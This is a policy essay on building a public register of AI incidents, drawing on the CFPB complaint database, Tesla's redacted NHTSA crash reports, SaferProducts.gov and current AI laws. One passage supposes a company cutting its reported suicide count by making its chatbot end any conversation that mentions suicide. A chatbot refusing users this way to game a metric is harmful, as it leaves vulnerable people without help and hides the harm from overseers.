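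The number is useless if the firm has already deleted the records. Suppose a firm deletes conversations after 30 days and the user reports on day 40. The firm could delete the text but keep the model version and a hash for a year. A hash is a short code computed from the text. If the user has saved an exact copy, anyone can recompute the code and check whether the copy matches the original. This would also expose invented chat logs, which are now easy to write with AI.

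### A sample form

Longpre and colleagues built a form with only six required fields, and up to 30 for people who can supply more. Sidhu and colleagues would let people mark an answer as known, estimated or unknown. The sample below uses both ideas.

> *Questions 1 to 5 are required, but you may answer "don't know".*
>
> 1. What happened? Use your own words. (Do not upload sexual images of children, even as evidence. Use the link to the authorities instead.)
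> 2. Which product or organisation was involved?
> 3. When and where did it happen? Is the date exact or estimated?
> 4. What harm followed, or nearly followed? *Death / injury / lost money or records / unfair refusal / other / none so far*
> 5. Who are you? *Person affected / relative / worker / health professional / police or other official / researcher / other*
> 6. Is anyone still in danger?
> 7. Do you have a conversation link, a letter or a reference number? Attach a copy if you can.
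> 8. Could anything else have caused the harm?
> 9. Has it happened more than once? (Do not repeat anything dangerous to find out.)
> 10. Whom else have you told, and when?
> 11. Do you compete with the firm, have a legal claim against it, or expect payment for this report?
> 12. How can the register contact you? (Optional.)
> 13. Which of these do you allow? *Give the firm my name / let the firm send the register this conversation / publish my account without personal details*
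>
> *You will receive a report number. Keep it.*

Question 1 includes the warning because merely possessing such images can be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave any guidance about this. Question 11 follows a suggestion from Matias and Zhang, who want strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. An analyst should know if a report came from a rival, even though it may be accurate.

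Contact details are optional because fear keeps some people from reporting. Bommasani and colleagues note that some government systems accept confidential or anonymous reports for the same reason. A link to the conversation may let the firm identify the user's account, but without one the firm may be unable to find the records. The form should explain this before the person decides whether to include a link.

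### Workers, researchers, doctors and police

Workers may know about incidents that no user could detect, such as a safety filter that failed for a week. California's SB 53 forbids frontier model developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent these reports. Large developers must give the same employees an anonymous way to report internally.

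The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most of the support staff who read users' complaints. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the firm, but not reports to the public. California's general whistleblower law protects more workers, but mainly when they report a suspected legal violation, and a chatbot can contribute to a death without anyone breaking the law.

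The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide. It would protect those who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Such a danger could include a chatbot that repeatedly encourages suicide. To support a public register, either law would have to name it as a body to which workers may safely report.

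Researchers can test a system deliberately and often describe a flaw precisely, but they may not know where to report it. Many of the researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted had never heard of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a flaw affects several firms' models, the researcher has to fill in a different form for each firm, with anywhere from seven to 53 fields. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, can send one report to many recipients. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that coordination centres tag reports by model and type of harm, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about one of its Llama models.

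Researchers also need a safe harbour, a promise that a firm will not sue them or close their accounts for testing in good faith. Longpre and colleagues call such protection essential. A voluntary promise is weak, because the firm can withdraw it or decide that an embarrassing test was not in good faith. A statute could protect anyone who uses their own accounts, avoids other people's data, does no more damage than the test requires and reports what they find. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. That policy doesn't bind the firms, and it suits attempts to break into a system much better than tests for racial bias or bad medical advice.

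A doctor can supply a diagnosis, the date symptoms began and other possible causes, none of which a user can reliably judge. But a doctor will rarely suspect a chatbot without asking whether the patient consulted one. US privacy rules let doctors report to public health authorities without the patient's permission. A new register would need the legal status of a public health authority, or doctors would have to get the patient's consent for each report.

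Reports from police and coroners matter most when the user has died, because they may be the only people with access to the phone. They can also be the victims, as in Philadelphia. With a short direct form, officials could get a report number, and so preserve the firm's records, on the day they find the conversation.

### Contracts that keep people quiet

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that bar or penalise customers' product reviews. A chatbot company therefore cannot use its ordinary terms of service to forbid customers from describing a dangerous answer. The Act also covers performance assessments, which could help an individual who publishes test results.

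It protects only individuals, so it doesn't help a hospital that buys an AI product. It does not cover employment contracts or settlements that a firm has negotiated with an injured person's family. It also applies to what people publish rather than how they use a product, so a firm can probably still forbid them to bypass safeguards or send thousands of automated questions, which is how many researchers find flaws.

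Other US laws suggest ways to close the gaps. Under a 2016 health-care law, makers of certified health-records software may not stop customers from discussing the software's safety problems. A securities rule bans using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI's past exit terms are one reason to want clear rules for AI employees. Until May 2024, the company's exit papers told departing staff they could lose vested shares unless they promised not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public.

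An AI law could cover all these contracts in one clause:

> No contract, settlement or term of use may prevent or penalise reporting to the register or supplying evidence about a report. Any term that does so is void.

If a family could sell its right to report, the firms with the most to hide would pay the most for it, and the next family would have no warning. The clause prevents such sales, but firms might then offer smaller settlements, and some families would rather have the money. The clause limits that loss by leaving the sum and the negotiations confidential. It also doesn't oblige anyone to report.

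### False, duplicate and mass-produced reports

The CFPB received 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, up from 3,187,900 in 2024 and about 352,400 in 2019. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the 2025 total. According to *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026), the Bureau blamed credit-repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records, and social media influencers who encourage followers to complain. It also blamed AI agents for helping people flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints.

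Part of the total comes from the way the Bureau counts. A person with an error in their credit record can complain about up to four companies in one session, and the Bureau counts a complaint for each. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the Bureau gave no evidence of widespread abuse. The Center thinks the numbers reflect real errors.

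The companies' responses do not settle the dispute. The three national credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with a remedy other than money, such as a correction, up from 1.3 million in 2024. The CFPB said the bureaus were updating and deleting more inaccurate records than before, which suggests that many complaints had merit. However, it also found that companies used the non-monetary category inconsistently. National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* describes credit-repair firms that use automated disputes to overload investigations until accurate but unfavourable entries disappear.

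Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) summarises new checks the Bureau announced on June 24, 2026. People who create an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number. Anyone who helps with a complaint must disclose that they helped. The Bureau plans to validate postal addresses and is considering a new category for people who appear to abuse the process. It also tells people with credit-record errors to dispute them with the credit bureau before complaining to the Bureau.

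An AI register would probably face similar floods. In 2013 the CFPB listed the effort of filing a complaint as one of its protections against manipulation, but language models have since removed most of that effort. Checking every report by hand would be impossible. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues report in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models for the government, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024. A register with that budget and the CFPB's volume of complaints could spend about $1.50 on each report.

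### What each filter would lose

**Identity checks.** Verifying phone numbers makes it harder for one person to pose as many. It does little to stop mass reports organized by credit-repair firms or influencers, whose clients and followers are real people with their own phones. It also keeps some honest people from reporting, including those without their own mobile, employees afraid of exposure, and teenagers who do not want their parents to know what they told a chatbot.

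Suppose a register receives 2,000 honest reports and 8,000 fake ones in a month, and a phone check blocks 20% of the honest reports and 70% of the fakes. That leaves 1,600 honest reports and 2,400 fakes. The honest share doubles from 20% to 40%, but the register loses 400 honest reports, which may describe different harms from the 1,600 that passed. If the register instead accepts all 10,000 and uses the check only to decide which ones staff read first, it gets most of the benefit, and staff can still search the 400 later.

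An AI incident register should detect duplicate reports by comparing the conversation link, date, product and person affected, and should ignore the writing style. Wording is unreliable because 50 people who ask the same chatbot to write up their complaints may send nearly identical text about 50 separate injuries, and one spammer can ask the chatbot for 50 versions of a single invented story. The register should merge reports of the same event, such as a patient's and a doctor's, but keep both accounts. It should count different people harmed by the same fault as separate incidents, because their number is one of the most useful facts it can collect.

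**Rate limits.** US trade groups have suggested restricting complaints from the same internet address, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*. This could block legitimate reports from a hospital, library or homeless shelter, where everyone may share one address, and a determined spammer could get around it by renting thousands of addresses. A limit on reports per conversation would be harder to evade, since each extra report would require another conversation with the product. Someone could still set an AI agent to provoke a rival's chatbot a thousand times and report every bad answer, but the pattern would be visible in the rival's logs, and the register could group the reports as one researcher's test. Hospitals and legal-aid clinics that report for many people could register for a higher limit.

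**Complaining to the firm first.** The sample form asks whom the person has told, but does not require them to have contacted the firm. Such a requirement would give the firm time to offer a settlement or delete records before the case reached the register. The CFPB can point to a statutory procedure for correcting credit records, but AI incidents have no equivalent. In 88% of the credit-reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, consumers said they had already gone to the company, though the CFPB notes that the companies' own figures differ.

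These filters should not reject a report merely because AI helped write it. AI produces spam, but it also helps people with poor English or a brain injury give a clear account. The register's operator can instead ask for evidence of the event, such as the conversation and its hash.

The firm should not make the final decision about which reports are fake. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud, and the CFPB does not publish complaints returned this way. One national credit bureau returned more than 90% of them, so more than 420,000 complaints stayed out of the public database after a single company objected. That company may attract more fraud than its rivals, but it may also apply the label more freely, and the CFPB has acknowledged that companies use categories like this one differently.

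An AI register could let firms dispute a report but require evidence for each objection, and keep the report visible as "disputed" until the register's staff had decided. If a firm filed 469,800 objections, too many to read, staff could investigate a random sample of 400. If 40 of the disputed reports in the sample turned out to be honest, the best estimate would be about 47,000 honest reports in total, with a likely range of 33,000 to 61,000. The register could then accept that firm's objections only after reviewing each one.

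## What publication has changed in firms' behaviour

The CFPB's complaints also provide the best evidence on whether publishing reports does more than giving them to a regulator. The Bureau first published mortgage complaints on March 28, 2013, releasing 44,857 that dated back to December 1, 2011. The Bureau and the banks already knew about them, so if banks with many complaints then began to fare differently from banks with few, the most likely reason is that other people could now see the complaints.

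The release included only the bank's name, the product, the type of problem, the customer's ZIP code, the date, and the bank's response, with no narratives.

### Customers went elsewhere

Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, analysed 29 million mortgage applications to 118 large banks between 2011 and 2015. They divided the number of complaints in the release about each bank in each county by the number of mortgages the bank had made there in 2011, to adjust for the bank's size there.

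Comparing applications before and after the release would not be enough. A bank with many complaints may be losing customers anyway, and a county with many complaints may be in a housing slump. Dou and Roh illustrate their solution with two counties in Illinois. Wells Fargo had many complaints in both, while Bank of America had many in McHenry County but few in Kendall County. The percentages below are invented:

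| Change in applications after the release | McHenry | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | −15% (many complaints) | −4% (few complaints) |
| Wells Fargo | −12% (many complaints) | −10% (many complaints) |
| Bank of America minus Wells Fargo | −3 points | +6 points |

Compared with Wells Fargo, Bank of America did nine points worse in McHenry County, where it had many complaints. A slump in McHenry would have hurt both banks there, and a national scandal at Bank of America would have hurt it in both counties, so neither explains the nine points. This triple-differences comparison can still be wrong if something else affected one bank in one county in 2013.

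In the real data, banks with more complaints in a county lost more applications there. After the release, an increase in complaints of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values vary) went with 10.5% fewer applications, with a margin of error from about 7% to 14%. The gap was absent in 2012 and 2013, appeared in 2014 and lasted through 2015.

Dou and Roh tested other explanations for the loss of mortgage applicants. Local trouble at a bank should also have reduced its small-business lending, but that lending did not change. If a generally bad reputation were driving customers away, complaints about the bank's credit cards should also have predicted the loss, but they did not.

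The 10.5% may still overstate what a bank lost. When Dou and Roh compared only banks of similar size, the estimated effect shrank by more than half, although matching banks on profitability made it larger. The comparison also counts some customers twice. If one applicant moves from a bank with many complaints to a bank with few, the gap between the two banks grows by two applications. Many applicants probably did move, because total applications to the large banks did not fall more in counties with more complaints.

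Few borrowers are likely to search a government database before choosing a lender, but others can do it for them. Dou and Roh cite NerdWallet, a personal finance website that considers complaints per loan when it rates lenders. The fall in applications was larger in states where Google searches for "CFPB" had risen most, and in states with more consumer groups that defended the database. But in poorer counties, and at banks that the CFPB later penalised over mortgages, white applicants avoided lenders with serious complaints more than minority applicants did, which Dou and Roh link to unequal access to digital information.

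The evidence that banks then treated borrowers better is less direct. A bank with unusually many complaints one month tends to have fewer the next, even if it does nothing. Dou and Roh therefore measured how quickly complaints returned to normal. An excess of 100 complaints in one month was typically followed by an excess of about 44 the next month before the release, and 37 afterwards. The change came from banks with above-average numbers of complaints, as one would expect if they were fixing problems sooner. But publicity may also have prompted more one-off complaints, which would make one month's count a poorer guide to the next even if service hadn't improved.

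The loss of applications faded in 2016 and 2017. Dou and Roh see this as consistent with banks having improved. It could also mean that complaints from 2012 had stopped influencing people's choice of lender.

### Rivals moved in

A bank's competitors can also use the complaints against it. *Learning from Peers* (Dou, Hung, She and Wang, 2024) found that after the CFPB released its complaint database, rival banks raised their mortgage approval rates more in places where the banks in the database had more complaints. The rivals also opened more branches there and were more likely to advertise jobs. Public Citizen reports these findings in *Study finds CFPB complaint database affects mortgage approval rates–of rival banks*.

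Any lender entering an unfamiliar market risks attracting applicants whom the established banks rejected for good reason. But if the complaints show that an established bank handles applications badly, some of the people it rejected are probably safe borrowers, and the newcomer can lend to them with more confidence.

Several details support this account. The effect was weaker where rivals already knew the local market, where other information about the established banks was available, and where rivals worried less about bad loans because they sold their mortgages on. It came mainly from severe complaints and complaints about how banks decided whom to lend to. Places with many complaints may attract lenders for other reasons, such as a recovering housing market, but that would not so easily explain why rivals with the least local knowledge reacted most.

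This is an argument for publishing even short entries in an AI register, because the rivals apparently learned something useful from a release with no narratives.

### Banks with past penalties reacted most

Banks that customers had complained about also changed their lending. Mazur (2022), in *Are the Voices of Customers Louder When They Are Seen?*, followed 60 banks from 2011 to 2016 and compared them much as Dou and Roh did. After the release, a bank with one standard deviation more complaints in a county approved about half a percentage point more of its applications there. The average approval rate was 70%. (The dissertation gives the rise as 0.07% of the average rate, but its own formula produces 0.7%.) The rise was about one percentage point in low- and moderate-income areas and about 0.3 points in better-off areas.

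Mazur thinks banks were trying to avoid trouble with regulators. US bank supervisors examine how well banks serve poorer areas, so lending more there is an obvious way to please them. The effect in poorer areas was about twice as large in states with strong consumer-protection laws as in other states. The effect was also clear among banks that regulators had previously penalised over consumer matters, but not among the rest. An upcoming examination of a bank's lending in poorer areas made no difference by itself, but previously penalised banks with an examination due raised their approval rates in those areas by about 7% of the average.

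This suggests that publication works better when someone can punish the firm, but it does not show that the public had to see the complaints. The CFPB had them before March 2013, but state agencies and the banks' other supervisors probably did not have the full set, so sending it to them in confidence might have had some of the same effect. Customers may also explain part of the effect, since a bank losing applicants has a reason to approve more of those who remain.

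Approval rates in the poorer areas rose significantly only for borrowers with above-median incomes. Mazur points out that a bank gets the same regulatory credit for a loan in a poorer area whether or not the borrower is poor. Banks could therefore improve the figure that examiners look at without lending more to the people who find it hardest to borrow. Mazur found no significant rise in bad loans, but could only estimate them roughly for each county.

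### Depositors and investors

Banks also depend on lenders, including depositors. In the United States, deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account ownership, so people and firms with larger balances have a reason to watch for trouble.

*Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2025) studied 722 mid-sized banks from 2010 to 2019. Each additional complaint in a quarter was associated with 0.2% lower uninsured deposits, though chance could plausibly explain this result. Insured deposits did not change significantly. The evidence was stronger for complaints about bank accounts. Uninsured deposits were about 6% lower when all of a bank's complaints in a quarter were about accounts than when none were.

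Banks with published complaints in a county also offered higher interest rates on fixed-term deposits there, by about 0.7% in relative terms. A rate of 2% would become 2.014%, which would have cost the banks very little. Jou and colleagues interpret the higher rates as an attempt to attract money to replace the deposits the banks had lost.

These results are much weaker evidence about the effects of publication than the mortgage studies, because Jou and colleagues compare banks with more and fewer complaints, not published and unpublished complaints. Something else may cause both the complaints and the withdrawals. For example, complaints against Wells Fargo jumped in 2016, around the time it was fined for opening accounts without customers' consent. A depositor who left then had probably seen the news and did not need a complaint database.

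The size of the effect also raises doubts. The average CFPB-supervised bank in the sample had about $3.2 billion in uninsured deposits, so 0.2% is more than $6 million. One published complaint is unlikely to move that much money. More plausibly, complaints are a sign of larger problems that depositors learn about in other ways.

Yang (2025), in *Discussion on "Disciplining Banks through Disclosure"*, similarly objects that bad management could cause both complaints and withdrawals, and notes that the effect was concentrated in less profitable banks. Jou and colleagues found that the difference in the effect between more and less profitable banks was not statistically significant, which leaves both explanations open. Yang also points out that the people who complain are often not the people with large deposits. For example, the complaints may come from mortgage borrowers and the large deposits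 from companies that keep their payroll at the bank.

Studies differ on whether share prices reacted to publication. Dou and Roh found that the shares of 60 supervised banks fell by about half a percent a day, relative to the market, over the five trading days around the March 2013 release. Banks with more complaints fell further, and the losses had not reversed six months later. In an earlier draft of their study, Jou, Kleymenova and colleagues (2024) found no significant reaction to the same release. Their main sample left out the largest banks, which receive most of the complaints, so the reaction may have been limited to those banks.

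### When a public record changes the wrong thing

Publication has a mixed record in other fields too. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Dou and Roh cite restaurant hygiene cards as a disclosure policy that worked and the publication of patient-safety data as one that did not.

Public reporting can do harm, as it did in heart surgery. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons can often see risks that the adjustment misses, and can lower their published rates by turning away patients with those risks. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared older heart patients in the two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after publication. Patients became better matched to hospitals, but surgeons also shifted towards healthier patients. They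 concluded that, at least in the short run, publishing the rates raised spending and worsened health outcomes, especially for the sickest patients.

AI companies could do something similar. If a register counts suicides after chatbot use, a company can cut its total by having the chatbot end any conversation that mentions suicide. This would make some users safer, but others would lose the only place where they felt able to talk, and the register would probably never receive a report about them. A company that sells diagnostic software could avoid hospitals with the most difficult patients. A register should therefore also accept reports of harm from refusals and withdrawn services, though these will be harder to recognise.

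Workplace safety is a more encouraging example, and it provides a cleaner test than most of the bank studies. In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff of roughly $40,000. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had usually committed similar violations and paid nearly the same fine, so the main difference was the publicity. Johnson (2020) used this comparison in *Regulation by Publicity* and found that, after a press release, inspectors recorded 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the named employer. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

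Most of that benefit came from firms that the press release did not name. They seem to have feared being named next, and especially how their own workers would react. OSHA was also announcing violations it had investigated, which are more credible than unchecked complaints. An AI regulator could likewise send confirmed cases to the press and the firm's competitors, instead of only adding them to a database.

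### What carries over to AI

Customers can punish a firm only if they can switch to another. The fall in mortgage applications was more than twice as large in counties with more competition among lenders. People who use a chatbot at home can switch within minutes, so published incidents might affect which one they use. A patient cannot choose the software that summarises hospital notes, and a job applicant cannot choose the system that sorts applications. The hospital or employer chooses, so incident reports have to reach its purchasing department.

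Even then, the purchaser may not mind the harm. In the mortgage market, people reading the complaints risked the same treatment as those who had written them. But an employer that buys a hiring tool suffers little when the tool rejects qualified older applicants, and may never learn who they were. Even many published reports could leave sales unchanged unless the applicants sue or a regulator acts. For this kind of harm, publication would have to change firms' behaviour mainly through lawyers, journalists and officials.

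Borrowers know which bank they use, but people using a travel company's chatbot may not know whose model it runs on, so they can't avoid a model they have read has a dangerous fault. Each public entry should name both the product and the model, and deployers should have to tell users which model a product runs on. Without that disclosure, only customers large enough to demand the information in a contract would benefit from entries that name the model.

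Customers may also react only after the AI model that caused the harm is gone. Applications did not fall until the year after the CFPB's release, when the oldest complaints were more than two years old, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months. The new version may be better or worse, but the record would still show how often a developer releases faulty models and how quickly it corrects them.

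Learning by rivals is probably the effect that carries over best to AI. Leading developers build their models in similar ways, so a fault in one is a reason to test the others. Competitors also need less persuading than customers, because they have engineers who can understand a report and a commercial reason to advertise that their own product has passed the test. An AI developer that learns from a rival's incidents could gain customers such as hospitals, much as the bank that learned from a rival's complaints gained borrowers.

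Regulators may put less pressure on AI developers than they did on banks. Bank supervisors examine lending in poorer areas about every three years on average, and Mazur found the clearest reaction among banks that supervisors had already penalised. US AI developers do not yet face anything comparable. Publishing incidents is therefore a poor substitute for enforcement, though it could show an attorney general where to begin. Funders' reactions are harder to predict, because an investor in a private AI company may have to wait years to sell, whereas a bank depositor can withdraw money in a day.

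The operators of a new register could measure how publication affects firms by collecting reports on minor incidents for a year, then publishing them one product category at a time, a few months apart and in random order. If firms in the published categories corrected faults or lost customers sooner than firms in unpublished categories, publication would be the likely cause. The experiment could include only incidents that firms had already dealt with, because warnings about serious or continuing danger would have to go out immediately.

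## Deciding what the public sees and what firms may withhold

Tesla's crash reports show how a company can meet a duty to report and still keep the public from learning what happened. NHTSA publishes the reports that carmakers send it under its Standing General Order, but lets them claim parts as confidential business information. For most of a year, Tesla made that claim for every crash narrative involving its driverless cars. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, it was the only operator to do so, while Waymo, Zoox and the others published detailed accounts.

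In 2026 Tesla dropped the claims and released all 17 narratives, which cover crashes from July 2025 to March 2026. In seven of them, another road user ran into a Tesla that was stopped or creeping forward at 2 mph. In eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a metal chain, an electrical pole or a parked tow truck. The other two involved a dog and a car reversing the wrong way. Much of what Tesla had hidden was therefore in its favour, but the redactions also hid two crashes in which a remote operator took over from the software and drove into a fence or a barricade. Tesla's narratives about its driverless cars have apparently stayed public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* quotes one from September 2026, about a pothole in Dallas.

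Tesla still hides almost everything about crashes involving Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated on October 15, 2026, counts nearly 4,000 Tesla crash reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9% of them, along with the software version and whether the car was operating in conditions the system was approved for. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no narratives. Electrek accepts that Tesla's high count may only reflect how much its customers use the systems.

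Electrek has matched some of the reports to fatal crashes covered in the local press, using details that stay public, such as the city, month, vehicle, speed and time. By mid-October it had matched nine. In Lake Mary, Florida, a man died when a truck hit his Model 3, which had stopped in a live lane of an interstate. State troopers could not explain why it was there. Tesla's report shows that driver assistance was on and the car's speed was zero. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) notes that Tesla redacted the reasons for two fatal stops of this kind. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches. None of this proves that the software caused the deaths, and the missing narratives might have shown that it was not at fault in some cases.

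### How a confidentiality claim works

NHTSA's limits on what companies can withhold look strict. The agency's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets them claim confidentiality for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. To hide part of a narrative, a company must bracket the specific words and send a supporting letter and a certificate. NHTSA's chief counsel then decides whether to accept the claim. Under the agency's general regulation, eCFR's *Confidential Business Information* (2003), a claim that is not specific enough may fail.

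The regulation is much weaker on timing. The words stay hidden until the chief counsel rules, and the chief counsel has no fixed deadline unless someone requests the material under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. The usual limit is then 20 working days, but the chief counsel can extend it. A company that loses generally has another 20 working days to ask for reconsideration, and the material stays hidden in the meantime. The company can also sue. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes a case in which Sunoco Pipeline challenged the Department of Transportation's decision to release documents, and a judge refused in 2023 to dismiss the challenge. Companies therefore gain from delay, and an AI developer would gain more than most because it may have replaced the model before anyone rules.

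Tesla's requests for confidentiality are brief. In March 2026, the company asked NHTSA to withhold data on eight crashes the agency had inquired about. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) argues that releasing the data would reveal how its software works, how its cars transmit data and how it investigates incidents. The request gives the same grounds for everything it marks as confidential.

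NHTSA has often ruled in Tesla's favour, so delay does not fully explain the redactions. When the *Washington Post* sued for crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its technology, The Drive reported. In March 2026 a federal judge let NHTSA withhold Tesla's narratives and software versions. According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the test is how the particular company customarily treats the information, not how its industry does. NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's requests, which gave Tesla reason to rely on secrecy. The judge found that disclosure would cause competitive harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), but left the data on operating conditions in dispute.

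Part of this reasoning is circular, since Tesla's habit of secrecy and the agency's habit of allowing it both counted in Tesla's favour. The openness of Tesla's competitors counted for little. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two senators asked NHTSA in June 2026 why it allowed the redactions. Consumer Reports told the agency that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

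Ruling on each claim would be feasible. If a lawyer spent half an hour on each of Tesla's nearly 4,000 narratives, the whole set would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year.

A new law can avoid most of the dispute by declaring the narrative public before anyone writes it. NHTSA already tells companies in its order that it will not keep the rest of the form confidential, so they can hardly claim that they expected secrecy for those fields.

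### A site that publishes unless the firm proves an error

Since 2011, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has run SaferProducts.gov, a public database where consumers, doctors, officials and others can report harm or a risk of harm from household products. Those who report must give contact details, affirm that the report is true and agree to publication, but the site does not show their names.

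The Commission aims to send the report to the manufacturer within five working days. The manufacturer can write a comment for publication beside it, ask the Commission to remove confidential information, or argue that the report is materially inaccurate, for example because it names the wrong product. The manufacturer has to supply the evidence. The report goes online ten working days after the Commission sends it. An objection about accuracy can delay publication by up to five more days. If the Commission hasn't decided by then, it publishes the report and can correct or remove it later.

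| | NHTSA crash reports | SaferProducts.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report | The manufacturer | Consumers, doctors, officials and others |
| What the public sees while nobody rules | A redacted narrative | The full report, once the date arrives |
| Deadline for a ruling | None, unless someone makes a FOIA request | The publication date |
| The firm's reply | No separate field | Appears beside the report if the firm wishes |

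The comparison makes the Commission look slightly better than it should, because a parent's account of a broken cot is less likely to contain trade secrets than a manufacturer's report. Product-safety law also keeps most of what manufacturers report about defects confidential, so SaferProducts.gov doesn't show how they would write if the public could read those reports.

A firm can also ask a court to block a report. In 2011 a company sued to stop the Commission from posting a report that linked the company's product to a baby's death. It asked to sue under a false name and to seal the case. In 2012 the district judge ruled that the report was misleading and barred its publication. He also let the company remain "Company Doe", sealed much of the file and released an opinion with many of the facts blacked out. Readers could learn that a company had won a case against a safety regulator, but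 not which product was involved or why the judge had rejected the evidence.

Three consumer groups, including Public Citizen, appealed against the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the sealing violated the public's First Amendment right of access to court records, and that a company's wish to protect its reputation did not justify it. The court also rejected the company's use of a false name and ordered the whole case unsealed. The company was Ergobaby, which makes baby carriers.

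The report itself never went on the site, because the Commission had dropped its own appeal. That outcome is defensible if the report was misleading. An AI register will receive false reports too, and firms need a way to challenge them. But the public should be able to see who brought any successful challenge and why it succeeded. Otherwise, firms could remove true reports the same way.

### What the AI laws keep from the public

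The main AI laws send incident reports to officials and promise the public little more than summaries.

| Law | Who receives the report | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An annual report with anonymised, aggregated information, from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |
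| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities, which inform the European Commission | No regular publication of incidents |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | No regular publication of incidents |

SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law. The exemption seems to cover reports from members of the public as well as developers, but it doesn't stop people from publishing their own accounts. Officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The annual summary must leave out anything that would compromise these.

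Anonymised totals work well for common events in large industries but are nearly useless for rare events among a few developers. If a summary records three incidents, a hospital cannot tell whether its supplier had all three or none. The state might even have to leave out the type of failure, because that could identify the firm.

SB 53 has a much better rule for the safety documents that developers must publish than for incident reports. A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. California could have applied the same rule to incident reports.

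New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so New York's reports are unlikely to be much more open than California's. The state's freedom-of-information law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would seriously harm a company's competitive position. The governor's office announced that the new office would publish annual reports, which would be far more useful if they named products.

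In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under it, but doesn't make the existence of every incident secret. General EU product law requires national authorities to publish what they consider relevant to protecting users, subject to confidentiality. Whether the public hears of an incident may therefore depend on which country's authority receives the report. Entries in the Act's public database of high-risk systems show whether a provider has recalled a system, but don't list the incidents that led to the recall.

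None of these laws stops a firm from publishing its own report, but the firms most willing to publish are probably not the ones a public record most needs to cover. An agency can also let firms keep information secret through its own exemptions, which is a separate weakness that a statute has to address.

### Settlements and sealed court files

A lawsuit can reveal what a regulator keeps secret, at least until the parties settle. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla "quietly resolved" a case over a fatal 2023 crash that had led to a defect investigation. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers who had used Character.AI's chatbots, and did not disclose the terms.

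Trials can reveal much more. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) discusses crash data that Tesla had tried to keep from the court. If Tesla had settled early, the public would probably have learned much less.

Secrecy in lawsuits takes several forms, which need different remedies. Most settlements are private contracts that are never filed with a court. The Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the US federal courts, found in 2004 that fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases had a sealed settlement agreement. In nearly all of those with sealed agreements, the complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff says happened, remained public. A ban on sealed agreements would therefore change little by itself.

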